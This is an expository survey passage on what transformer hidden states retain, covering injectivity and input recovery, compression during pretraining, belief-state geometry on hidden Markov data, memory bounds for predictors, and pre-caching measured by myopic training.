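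Models that answer questions about images also keep details irrelevant to the question. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three such models yes-or-no questions like "is there a blue sphere in the image?" Simple classifiers could read the sphere's size and material and the colours of other objects almost perfectly from the residual stream. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that residual connections tend to preserve information, and that a general-purpose model has no information about what the next question will be. So although non-invertibility means that next-token training doesn't guarantee retention, it doesn't follow that training erases whatever the next token doesn't need.

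### Why different texts almost never share a state

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, seem to contradict Badger. They prove that, with probability one, no two different texts give a transformer exactly the same last-token vector. Mathematicians call such a map injective. The proof has four steps:

1. Take two texts and consider the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, which means that near every point a power series describes it exactly. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve drawn on a sheet of paper.
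2. It isn't zero everywhere, because some parameters separate the texts. For example, an attention head can focus on the first token where they differ and copy it to the end.
3. Developers draw the initial parameters at random from a continuous distribution, so the chance of hitting a set with no volume is zero.
4. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend a region of parameters, but it can't flatten a region with volume into one without. The chance of a collision therefore remains zero after any finite number of steps.

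There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so the result holds for all of them at once. It assumes smooth components, random starting values, step sizes between 0 and 1, and exact arithmetic. Someone could still build a model with collisions by giving two tokens the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also tested six trained models on about 5 billion pairs of texts and found no collisions. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the two closest vectors were 0.62 apart, far above the collision threshold of 0.000001.

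An untrained network already has this kind of retention (step 3), and training doesn't destroy it (step 4), so it doesn't come from learning to predict. The theorem also sets no minimum distance between vectors. In the coin example, training could keep moving the final vectors for Ann and Bob closer together without ever making them equal.

### Distinct but hard to decode

Badger takes as given that language models are invertible in this exact sense, and examines whether the inverse can be found with a reasonable amount of computation. The answer depends heavily on which vectors the decoder gets.

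Nikolaou and colleagues' recovery algorithm, SIPIT, needs the vector at every position. Working from left to right, it tries candidates for each token until the model produces the observed vector at that position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, in 28 seconds on average. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so each prompt takes at most about a million trials. With only the last vector, the algorithm can't check one token at a time, and a brute-force search would have to cover 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible texts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

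A wider search can also recover more text from the same states. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed 10-token prompts from GPT-2's last-layer states. The share they recovered exactly rose from 66.9% to 97.5% as they considered more candidate tokens.

Whether a model's states for different inputs stay distinct also depends on numerical precision. If a model stores Ann as 0.500000001 and Bob as 0.500000002, the states are distinct, but rounding to six decimal places makes them identical. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in Llama and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a small number at 4 bits. For the pairs of texts that were hardest to separate, the distance per changed token shrank as the texts got longer. In a small GPT-2 that von Strauss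 trained from scratch, these measures of separation did not change systematically during training, as we would expect if they depended mainly on the architecture.

Rounding can make information harder to extract long before it causes collisions. In an experiment in *Language Mixers IV*, an article on Badger's website, an encoder passed a compressed vector to a next-token decoder. Rounding that vector to an 8-bit format raised the loss from 2.26 to 4.86. Adding noise during training to imitate the rounding made the vector much more robust. Rounding then raised the loss only from 2.56 to 2.58 after 100,000 steps, but from 2.42 to 2.67 after 200,000.

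### What pre-training keeps and discards

If every text has its own state, then in the exact sense the model has discarded nothing. To study what training discards, researchers need a measure that ignores tiny differences. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, use one that compares each vector's direction with a set of random reference directions and records roughly where it points. From these records they estimate two quantities, averaged over all layers:

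- *Complexity* is how much the vectors reveal about the input.
- *Expressivity* is how much they reveal about the text that follows.

The ratio of expressivity to complexity measures how much of the retained information is relevant to prediction. Conklin and colleagues set out to test the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network first learns about its targets and then discards irrelevant details of its input.

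OLMo2 7B, an open model with published training checkpoints, followed this pattern. Expressivity rose early in training. About when the next-token loss began to level off, complexity started to fall and the ratio moved towards its theoretical limit of 1. The 32B version behaved similarly. The 1B version completed the first phase but then fluctuated and drifted slowly away from the limit, so lowering the loss doesn't automatically produce compression.

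Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues measured concerned the current token and the few before it. This fits the objective, since nearby words are usually the most helpful for predicting the next one. In larger models, less of the information concerned the token itself and more concerned its context. The method can't measure contexts longer than four tokens, because longer sequences rarely repeat in the sample of 10,000 texts. It therefore can't show how much a model retains of a sentence from 300 tokens earlier.

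Across 47 open models, the ratio had a correlation of 0.52 with average results on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost none, at 0.08. The results correlated more strongly, at 0.76, with how much information the vectors contained about which of two answers people had preferred. Further training after pre-training can increase this preference information while barely changing complexity. These correlations don't show that compression causes better performance, because better training could improve both. Conklin and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks generalised well without compressing.

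The falling complexity is compatible with injectivity, because two vectors can move close enough together to look the same on a coarse measure and still differ in their later decimal places.

### Training a model to remember

Badger used *memory models* to test whether next-token training could produce a good memory when the model can't access earlier chunks of text directly. An encoder compresses each 256-token chunk into one vector. A decoder then predicts the next token from the tokens of the current chunk and the vectors of earlier chunks, which are its only source of information about those chunks.

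Next-token training still produced vectors from which little text could be recovered. Badger then added a copying task in which the second half of a sequence repeats the first, so a model that remembers the first half can predict all of the second. In a harder version, the decoder receives only the vectors and no tokens. The table compares encoders trained together with the decoder to frozen encoders taken from an autoencoder.

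| Objective | Encoder | Next-token accuracy | Copying accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | Trained | 43.2% | 43.7% |
| Next token only | Frozen autoencoder | 42.3% | 42.6% |
| Next token and copying | Trained | 42.1% | 86.1% |
| Next token and copying | Frozen autoencoder | 40.8% | 82.7% |
| Next token and harder copying | Trained | 41.5% | 50.6% |
| Next token and harder copying | Frozen autoencoder | 40.4% | 52.6% |

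On the ordinary copying task, a model with no memory can guess the next word from the preceding ones, so 43% is no better than ordinary prediction. In the small models tested, adding the copying objective doubled that figure but made next-token prediction slightly worse, with accuracy about one percentage point lower and loss 0.08 higher.

The second row shows that a decoder may not use information it could learn to extract. A frozen autoencoder's vectors contain nearly the whole text in a form a decoder can learn to read, but a decoder trained only on next-token prediction didn't use them for copying. Ordinary text rarely repeats hundreds of tokens word for word, so the decoder got little training in copying.

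Even training directly on copying didn't help at first when the encoder was a frozen autoencoder. According to Badger, predicting from the visible tokens was easier than using the vectors, so the decoder learned to ignore the vectors and got stuck in that solution. Training the decoder to reproduce text from the vectors alone before giving it the tokens as well solved the problem. The same method failed with encoders from next-token training, whose vectors contained too little information for the decoder to learn from.

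With frozen encoders, combined training also raised the score on a code-completion benchmark from 13.2 to 16.5 and the summarisation score from 2.9 to 3.4, but accuracy at predicting a passage's last word fell from 18.7% to 17.2%. The models were small and many of their scores were close to zero, so this is only weak evidence that better recall helps with practical tasks.

Smooth transformers give different inputs different internal states before training, and continue to do so under almost any parameters. Next-token training rewards a model for retaining whatever improves prediction, which seems to be mostly recent context and the general subject. In Badger's experiments, word-for-word recall from a single vector appeared only when the training objective required it.

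## Belief states in models trained on hidden Markov data

For artificial data from a hidden Markov process, the best possible prediction has a known formula, so researchers can compare the information a trained network keeps from the past with the information the formula uses. They can't do this for ordinary text, because nobody can write down exactly which information from the past improves prediction.

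### A source with hidden states

A hidden Markov process has states that an observer never sees. At each step it randomly stays in its current state or moves to another, then emits a token. A common example is Mess3, which has three states and the tokens A, B and C. In the version used here, the process stays in its state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability x = 0.05. State 1 emits A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. State 2 favours B and state 3 favours C in the same way.

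The belief state is the probability of each hidden state, given the tokens so far. Write it as a row vector η, and let T⁽ᶻ⁾ be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i moves to state j and emits token z. After token z, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ᶻ⁾).

Before any tokens, each state has probability 1/3. If the first token is A, the belief becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Now suppose the second token is B:

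| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Allowing for a possible move | 0.773 | 0.114 | 0.114 |
| Multiplied by the probability of emitting B | 0.058 | 0.097 | 0.009 |
| Belief after A and B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |

State 2 is now the most likely, but the earlier A still makes state 1 much more likely than it would otherwise be. Without that A, state 1 would have a probability of only 0.075.

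### What the best predictor has to keep

Two texts can have the same next-token prediction but different predictions for later tokens. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the example of a source that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit, starting at an unknown point in the cycle. After an opening 01, the random bit comes next, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after an opening 10, because either the 0 was the random bit and another 0 follows, or the 1 was the random bit and a 1 follows. If the next token is 0 in both cases, the token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case (010) and 1 in the second (100).

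If a recurrent network had merged 01 and 10 into one state, its best prediction at this point would give each possible next token a probability of 1/2, because the two openings are equally common. Its loss would be ln 2 ≈ 0.69 on a token that the best predictor gets right with certainty. Shai and colleagues cite a more general theorem that a recurrent network can predict every next token as well as possible only if its state contains all the information from the past that bears on any part of the future. The belief state contains exactly that information, provided the hidden Markov model has no redundant states.

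The theorem doesn't apply directly to transformers, as Shai and colleagues acknowledge. A transformer can use attention to look up earlier tokens, so its vector after 10 doesn't have to differ from its vector after 01. To minimise the loss, the network only has to be able to recover the distinction when it affects a prediction. Training may still lead the network to store the distinction early, because gradients from losses at later positions reach earlier vectors through attention.

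The optimum also doesn't determine how a network represents the belief. The network could store the logarithms of the three probabilities, or any other code that a later layer can decode. If researchers find the probabilities themselves laid out in a simple geometric arrangement, that arrangement is a result of training that the optimum alone doesn't explain.

### Reading beliefs from the residual stream

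Shai and colleagues trained small transformers, with four layers and a residual stream of width 64, on 10-token texts from known sources. They calculated the exact belief for every input, then used linear regression to approximate it from the network's internal vector a as Wa + c, where W is a fitted matrix and c a fitted vector.

For Mess3, the exact beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle where each corner represents certainty about one state. The beliefs read from the final layer formed nearly the same fractal. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because the pattern emerged gradually during training, held up when the researchers fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, and collapsed to the centre of the triangle when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs.

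But Mess3 can't show that a network represents more than its next-token prediction. In the version above, the probability that A comes next is 0.114 plus 0.659 times the probability of state 1, and the same holds for B with state 2 and C with state 3. The next-token probabilities therefore form the same fractal as the beliefs, scaled and shifted, so any linear read-out that can recover one can also recover the other.

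The second source, Random-Random-XOR, avoids this problem. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. It has 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same next-token prediction. Shai and colleagues compared the distances between these states in the linear read-out with the distances between the exact beliefs, and found an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95. For distances between next-token predictions, R² was 0.31. The regression was fitted to the beliefs, which favours them in this comparison, but it couldn't have separated states that the network represented identically.

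The full arrangement appeared only when the researchers joined the vectors from all layers. The final layer had lost many of the distinctions, which makes sense because it is used only to predict the next token. For both sources, the read-out improved as the loss fell.

Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts Random-Random-XOR perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly, so the linear arrangement isn't required even for this source. Gradient descent found a different solution. The experiments didn't test whether the trained networks used the beliefs they contained.

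### How attention approximates the update

Bayes' rule updates the belief one token at a time, while an attention layer processes all positions at once. With enough layers, a transformer can still approximate the exact result by multiplying the update matrices in pairs, then multiplying the products in pairs, and so on. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) uses this construction to combine the updates for t tokens with a number of layers proportional to log t. For 1,024 tokens, this takes about ten rounds of pairing.

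A single attention layer can't do this, and Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what it does instead. It starts from the average belief, π, and adds a separate correction for each token:

π + Σₛ [P(current state | token s) − π].

Each correction ignores all the other tokens. In the Mess3 example, adding the corrections for A and B to the average belief gives (0.51, 0.63, −0.14), while the exact belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). The sum can't be the final belief because it includes a negative probability, but it contains useful evidence that the feedforward layer can transform.

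In one-layer transformers trained on Mess3, the vectors after attention formed a fractal close to the one the formula predicts, and the vectors after the feedforward layer formed the fractal of exact beliefs. The formula fitted best when each state emitted its own token with a probability between 0.2 and 0.6.

The source also determined how quickly attention fell off with distance. The evidence a Mess3 token gives about the current state shrinks by a factor of 1 − 3x with every step, because the source may have changed state since. For x = 0.15 this factor is 0.55, and in a network trained at that value, attention to a token n places back fell off as roughly 0.55ⁿ. This decay lets the layer weight old evidence correctly, although the loss contains no term for it.

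When x is above 1/3, the factor is negative. The source is then more likely to move to each of the other states than to stay, so an A is evidence against state 1 one step later and for it two steps later. Attention weights can't be negative, and a transformer with one head predicted worse and formed an incomplete version of the belief geometry. With two heads, one handled the positive corrections and the other the negative ones, and the network reached the predicted solution. The need for a second head follows from the data in this case, whereas the argument from faster mixing depends on assuming that training would make good use of extra heads.

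### Data from several sources

Real training text comes from many sources, and a reader has to work out which one is active as well as what state it is in. In 2026, Ray, Riechers and Shai studied the simplest case, where each text comes entirely from one of several hidden Markov processes. Suppose someone picks one of two coins, which land heads with probability 0.75 and 0.25. Seeing two heads raises the probability that it is the first coin from 0.5 to 0.9. If each coin had hidden states of its own, the full belief would consist of a set of state probabilities for each coin, with the first coin's set multiplied by 0.9 and the second's by 0.1. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities in the wrong source's set shrink towards zero.

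Ray and colleagues trained transformers on texts from two versions of Mess3. A linear read-out recovered the belief over all six hidden states with an R² of about 0.985 on new texts, compared with 0.45 for an untrained network. Training accounts for the difference, but a fair amount of the information is available before training, as one would expect if different texts almost never share an internal state.

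The result goes beyond next-token predictions, because a distribution over six states has five independent numbers and a distribution over three tokens has only two. Ray and colleagues point out that a model could output the correct next-token probabilities without this geometry. They also found that the geometry emerged most cleanly when the network started with small weights. The starting weights therefore affect how the network arranges the beliefs, although they do not change the best possible predictions.

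### How fast the data forget

The value of memory depends on the source's mixing rate, which is how quickly the influence of its past fades. This is separate from the mixing time of a network's graph. Moving old information through the network quickly lowers the loss only if that information still helps predict the next token.

The table shows the lowest possible next-token loss on two versions of Mess3 for a predictor that sees only the last few tokens. These losses follow from the update rule. The slow source has x = 0.05, as before, and the fast source has x = 0.3.

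| Tokens seen | Slow source | Fast source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.099 | 1.099 |
| 1 | 0.858 | 1.095 |
| 2 | 0.813 | 1.095 |
| 3 | 0.798 | 1.095 |

In the slow source, the first token lowers the loss by 0.241, the second by 0.044 and the third by 0.015. In the fast source, the first token lowers it by less than 0.004 and the second by less than 0.0001. Even knowing the current hidden state exactly would lower the loss by only 0.006. A model trained on the fast source could ignore everything before the last token with almost no increase in loss, and if it started out doing so, gradient descent would have very little signal to change that.

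Akman, Feldman Starosta and colleagues (2026), in *When can Optimally Trained Transformers Achieve Near-Lossless Token Prediction for non-Markovian Data?*, generalise this. Let Δ be the gap between the lowest loss with M tokens and the lowest loss with the whole history. For any stationary source (one whose statistics don't change over time), the total variation distance between the short-memory and full-history predictions is at most √(Δ/2) on average. A small Δ therefore means that more memory would change the predictions little on average.

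### The window bound

For hidden Markov sources, Akman and colleagues also prove a bound that depends on the length of the window. If the next hidden state depends on the last N hidden states, then predicting from the last M tokens instead of the whole history causes an average error of at most

**α^⌊M/N⌋, where α = (1 − δ(T))(2 − δ(Q)).**

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. T gives the probabilities of moving between hidden states, Q gives the probabilities of emitting each token, and δ measures forgetting. For each pair of starting states, we add up the smaller of their two probabilities for every outcome, and δ is the lowest of these totals. δ(T) is 1 when the next state doesn't depend on the current one, and 0 when some pair of states has no possible next state in common.

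The two factors limit how far apart the beliefs of two readers can be if they start with different beliefs and then see the same tokens. Random movement of the hidden state multiplies the distance between their beliefs by at most 1 − δ(T). A new token can increase that distance, on average by a factor of up to 2 − δ(Q). If the product of the two factors is below 1, the readers eventually agree, and what the first reader knew from before the window no longer affects its beliefs.

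Suppose δ(T) is 0.6 and δ(Q) is 0.5. Then α = 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6. With N = 1 and a window of 12 tokens, the error is at most 0.6¹², or about 0.002. With N = 3, the source changes in blocks of three tokens, and T and Q describe whole blocks. If α is still 0.6, the same window covers four blocks, so the error bound is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13. Reducing it to 0.002 would take 36 tokens.

For the fast version of Mess3, δ(T) is 0.9 and δ(Q) is 0.225, so α is about 0.18 and three tokens bring the error below 0.006. For the slow version, δ(T) is only 0.15 and α is about 1.5, so the bound gives no information, although the table shows that the third token back adds very little. A small α therefore guarantees that a short memory is enough, but isn't necessary for it.

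The two coins are a more extreme example. The source never switches coins, so δ(T) is 0 and α is at least 1. Yet anyone who sees the last 50 flips can almost always tell which coin it is. A separate result from Akman and colleagues covers such cases. It shows that the error still goes to zero as the window grows if the hidden states' distributions over tokens are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others (even with negative weights), but it doesn't give a rate.

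The proof also shows that a low loss is weak evidence about internal structure. Akman and colleagues construct a transformer that copies the M tokens of the window into its last position, one per layer, and then looks up the right prediction for that window in a table. With three possible tokens and a window of 12, the table has 531,441 entries. This network never updates a belief, yet it predicts nearly as well as possible when the influence of earlier tokens fades quickly.

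A lookup table of this size is impractical for real text, and gradient descent may never find one. Akman and colleagues instead trained their networks with dynamic programming over a coarse grid of possible weights, because it guarantees the best solution on the grid. Average test loss was 2.84 for sources in the slow-forgetting half of both scales and 1.26 for those in the fast-forgetting half. But the lowest loss came from a source that never forgets because it cycles through its states in a fixed order. With only 98 training examples and three runs per setting, these results are weak support for the theory.

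### Recovering the spectrum of a four-state chain

The eigenvalues of a source's transition matrix, together called its spectrum, determine its mixing rate. For Mess3, the eigenvalues are 1 and 1 − 3x, and the second is the factor by which old evidence shrinks. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) tested whether a source's spectrum can be recovered from networks trained on that source.

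The source was a Markov chain with four states in a ring. At each step it stayed in place with probability 0.75 and moved to the next state with probability 0.25. Each token named the current state, so no state was hidden and earlier tokens did not help predict the next one. The transition matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.75 ± 0.25i. The complex pair comes from the one-way movement around the ring.

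Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different random starting points. All three predicted the next token with 74.8% accuracy, compared with a best possible 75%, but their weights were almost completely different. In each network, Schiffman then looked for directions in the 64-dimensional internal vector that both varied between inputs and affected the output. Keeping only three of these directions left accuracy unchanged, and removing those three reduced it to between 24% and 26%, which is about chance.

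These three-dimensional cores lay in nearly unrelated directions, at angles of 76 to 89 degrees to each other. To compare them despite this, Schiffman fitted a matrix to each core that predicted its coordinates at the next token from those at the current one. The eigenvalues of that matrix don't depend on which directions the network happens to use:

| | Complex pair | Real eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
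| Markov chain | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.50 |
| Network 1 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.51 |
| Network 2 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.49 |
| Network 3 | 0.75 ± 0.25i | 0.48 |

The remaining eigenvalue, 1, is the same for every such chain, so Schiffman left it out.

The match is less surprising than it looks, because the fitted matrix must have the chain's eigenvalues if the three coordinates depend only on the current token and place the four tokens at the corners of a tetrahedron. The eigenvalues come from the order of the tokens in the data, so the network doesn't have to calculate them. Any network with near-lowest loss also needs at least three dimensions in its final vector, because the four correct predictions differ in three independent ways and the step from that vector to the scores is linear.

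In a follow-up with 12 networks, random three-dimensional subspaces didn't recover the spectrum, so training still contributed something. It concentrated the information about the current token in a few directions that control the output. The optimum requires the four tokens to be distinguishable in those directions but doesn't fix their orientation. Gradient descent met this requirement every time, with a different orientation in each case.

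### How close gradient descent gets to exact beliefs

If lower loss always meant more accurate beliefs, longer training should keep improving the belief read-out. Farrugia-Roberts tested this in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) by training 16 transformers on Mess3 for 10 million steps, ten times as long as Shai and colleagues had. Both the excess loss (the loss above the best possible) and the read-out error kept falling, each roughly following a power law in the number of steps.

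In one further run of 100 million steps, the read-out error eventually began to rise again and then seemed to level off. Farrugia-Roberts suggests that the network was moving towards a nearby representation that it could express, since a transformer of finite size can't calculate the exact beliefs. It would have passed close to the exact beliefs on the way, which would explain why the error fell before rising. A simple model of this idea reproduced the shape of the curve but not its exact values. Because there was only one run, the rise could also be specific to that network.

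The evidence from language models trained on ordinary text is less direct, because nobody knows the text's true hidden states. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) avoids this problem by using a hidden variable with eight states to steer a language model as it writes, then training a second model on that text. The second model's residual stream contained a noisier version of the best possible beliefs. R² was about 0.08 higher than in a control that had seen the eight states just as often, which the paper attributes to the model having learned how one state constrains the next.

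Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open-weight models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov processes. The models had no further training, so they had to work out each process from the sequence itself. Their predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then settled. By the end, Qwen3.5-9B was typically about as accurate as a predictor that knows the process but uses only the last three to five letters. Linear read-outs nevertheless recovered the beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

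Some of this fit came from simpler information. Read-outs also scored surprisingly well on sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before, although for most processes they scored higher on the real sequences. The clearest evidence comes from two families of processes that Balcells and colleagues designed so that beliefs contain more information than next-token predictions. In both families, the models' internal vectors predicted the beliefs better than the true next-token probabilities could. As expected, they found no such advantage for Mess3.

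Balcells and colleagues also replaced the belief component of the vectors at the last ten positions. The model's output moved towards the prediction that fitted the new belief, which didn't happen when they inserted a random belief. But a belief includes the next-token prediction, and that part alone could have caused the change. In a further test, they altered only the part of the belief that doesn't affect the next-token prediction. They could detect the alteration in later layers, but couldn't establish whether it affected the model's predictions of later tokens.

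## Computation prepared for later tokens

A belief state can contain information that makes no difference to the next token and matters only several tokens later. Next-token training can favour storing this information because the loss is averaged over every position in the text, and attention lets the vector at one position affect predictions at later ones. Gradient descent therefore adjusts the computation at a word such as "cat" for both the prediction of the next word and the later predictions that use its vector.

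### The gradient for two tokens

Take a text with two predictions, one at position 1 and one at position 2, and call their losses ℓ₁ and ℓ₂. A transformer uses the same parameters θ at both positions, but it helps to label the two copies θ₁ and θ₂. The causal mask means that ℓ₁ depends only on θ₁. Position 2 can attend to position 1, so ℓ₂ depends on both copies. Leaving out the factor of ½ from averaging, the total loss is

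L = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂),

and setting both copies equal to θ gives the gradient

**∇L = ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ + ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁.**

The terms fit into a table:

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters at position 1 | ∂ℓ₁/∂θ₁ | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁ |
| Parameters at position 2 | 0 | ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₂ |

The diagonal terms adjust each position's computation to improve the prediction at that position. The off-diagonal term, ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁, adjusts the computation at position 1 to improve the prediction at position 2. A text with 64 predictions has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

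The off-diagonal signal passes through attention. In a single layer with one head, it reaches position 1 through that position's key and value vectors, and both terms include a factor of α₂₁, the attention weight from position 2 to position 1. If a later position's attention weight on an earlier one is zero, the earlier position therefore receives no training signal from it.

The diagonal and off-diagonal terms can conflict. Suppose position 1 stores a single number h, its own prediction is best when h = 1, and position 2 reads h unchanged and predicts best when h = 3. Let the losses at the two positions be ℓ₁ = ½(h − 1)² and ℓ₂ = ½(h − 3)². The full gradient is (h − 1) + (h − 3), so training settles at h = 2 with a total loss of 1. The diagonal term alone would lead to h = 1 and a total loss of 2. Including the off-diagonal term makes the prediction at position 1 worse by 0.5 and the one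 at position 2 better by 1.5. If position 1 could store two numbers, one for each prediction, there would be no conflict, but without the off-diagonal term, training would never change the number meant for position 2.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers had already found that a model's internal vectors often reveal something about tokens beyond the next one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, proposed two explanations:

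- *Pre-caching* means that the model computes features that don't help the present prediction but are useful for later ones.
- *Breadcrumbs* are features that the model computes for the present prediction and that later positions also happen to need.

To measure how much pre-caching matters, they used what they call *myopic training*, which removes the off-diagonal terms from the gradient. When a position attends to an earlier one, it reads a copy of the earlier vector, and no gradient flows back through the copy. The forward computation stays the same, and later positions can still learn to use the information in earlier ones. The *myopia gap* is how much higher the loss is with myopic training than with ordinary training.

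Myopic training is an unusually direct test of indirect selection. It removes only the signal through which later losses can shape earlier computation, and keeps the architecture, data and model size fixed. It also lets the rest of the network adapt, which removing a structure from a finished model does not. Any preparation for later tokens that still appears must have a cause other than that signal.

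The test is imperfect because part of a measured gap could come from poorer optimisation. Myopic training is meant to reach an equilibrium in which the shared parameters are the best ones for present predictions, given the earlier vectors, rather than to minimise one overall loss. Wu and colleagues prove that it converges under conditions that include strong convexity (a bowl-shaped loss), but the loss of a real transformer isn't strongly convex.

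### A task that rewards preparation

Wu and colleagues first built a task in which preparing for later tokens should help. The input is a sequence of 64 random numbers. With probability p, the target at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding numbers x; otherwise, it is the current number. The value of sin(10x) for the current number is therefore never useful at its own position.

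A two-layer transformer can compute each sine in the first layer and add up ten of them in the second. Without this preparation, the second layer has to compute ten sines at once, which is much harder for a network of the same size. The table shows the loss divided by p, which is 1.26 for a model that always outputs zero.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.007 |
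| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

After ordinary training, the first layer's output at each position contained the sine of that position's number. This held even at p = 0.01, where about 90% of the sines are never needed. The off-diagonal gradient was enough to produce a feature that is usually unused. Pre-caching is useful here but not strictly required, because a large enough second layer could compute all ten sines itself.

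### The cost of myopia in language models

Ordinary text rewards preparation much less. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 64-token passages and compared four versions:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Present prediction only, with earlier vectors from the frozen ordinary model | 3.26 |

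The myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of reading earlier positions, so most of what it needed from those positions was breadcrumbs. The last row measures how much ordinary training worsens prediction at the current position in order to help later ones. When a second network supplied the earlier vectors, so that each position only had to make its own prediction, the loss fell by only 0.02.

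Wu and colleagues conclude that small models do little pre-caching, but a gap of 0.12 isn't negligible. Freezing all queries and keys in Dong and colleagues' web-text experiment worsened results by about as much, though the models differ too much for a close comparison.

The gap also seems to grow with model size. In the Pythia family of open models, it increased with parameter count from 70 million to 2.8 billion. These runs started from checkpoints from ordinary training, so the myopic versions inherited features from the training signal being tested. An earlier forum post, *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, describes the same trend in models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but it gives no figures and describes the experiments as informal.

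Wu and colleagues found a clearer example of pre-caching in models trained to multiply numbers padded with zeros. The padding is easy to predict, so a model can use those positions to work on the answer. Extra padding made the ordinary model more accurate. But for pairs of five-digit numbers, padding each number with five extra zeros reduced the myopic model's accuracy from 39% to 5%, perhaps because the longer input made the relevant digits harder to find.

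### A feature can come from shared parameters

A third possibility, besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, is that a feature may be useless for the present prediction at one position but useful at another. Because both positions use the same parameters, training that builds the feature where it helps may lead the network to compute it everywhere. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call this circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. For any internal vector, they split the gradient into a direct part from the next prediction, a pre-cached part from later predictions that use the vector, and a shared part that doesn't pass through the vector.

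Rofin and colleagues applied this to a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The model represents squares that affect which moves are legal next and, less accurately, squares that don't. The researchers retrained the model with the same random seed and added up how far each part of the gradient moved it towards its final representation of a square. The table gives 95% confidence intervals.

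| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For the irrelevant squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero. Pre-caching contributed a little, but shared parameters seem to have contributed most. So a model can represent information it doesn't currently need mainly because it needs that information at other times, and myopic training alone wouldn't reveal this.

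Some mechanisms do depend on pre-caching. In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the model reads random tokens and then must output whichever token most often followed "A". In the natural solution, which resembles an induction head, the first layer marks each token that comes after an "A" and the second layer collects them. The marks don't help predict the random tokens, and no myopic model learned the task.

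Myopic training raised the loss of very small models on simple children's stories from 2.53 to 3.29. This gap of 0.76 is over six times the one in GPT-2, so model size can't be the only factor. Where each study blocks the gradient may explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues let the later position's loss train the matrices that turn earlier vectors into keys and values. Rofin and colleagues block the gradient after those matrices, which also prevents the model from learning how to make earlier tokens easy to find. Classifiers could still identify parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well from myopic and ordinary models, so this syntax didn't depend on pre-caching.

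### Separating the two jobs

If preparing for later tokens interferes with the present prediction, giving each job its own vector should help. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this by inserting an extra position after every token. The model makes its prediction at the extra position, and after a short window later positions can read only the original one. A control model has the same extra positions but uses them both for prediction and for long-term storage. These are the losses on held-out text:

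| Parameters | Standard | Extra positions, shared jobs | Extra positions, separate jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

Monea and colleagues emphasise that the advantage over the standard model grows with size, from 0.042 to 0.068. But the advantage over the control stays at about 0.02, so the growth comes from the extra computation. The benefit of separation itself is small and steady, and close to the 0.02 that GPT-2 gained when the computation at each position could focus on that position's own prediction.

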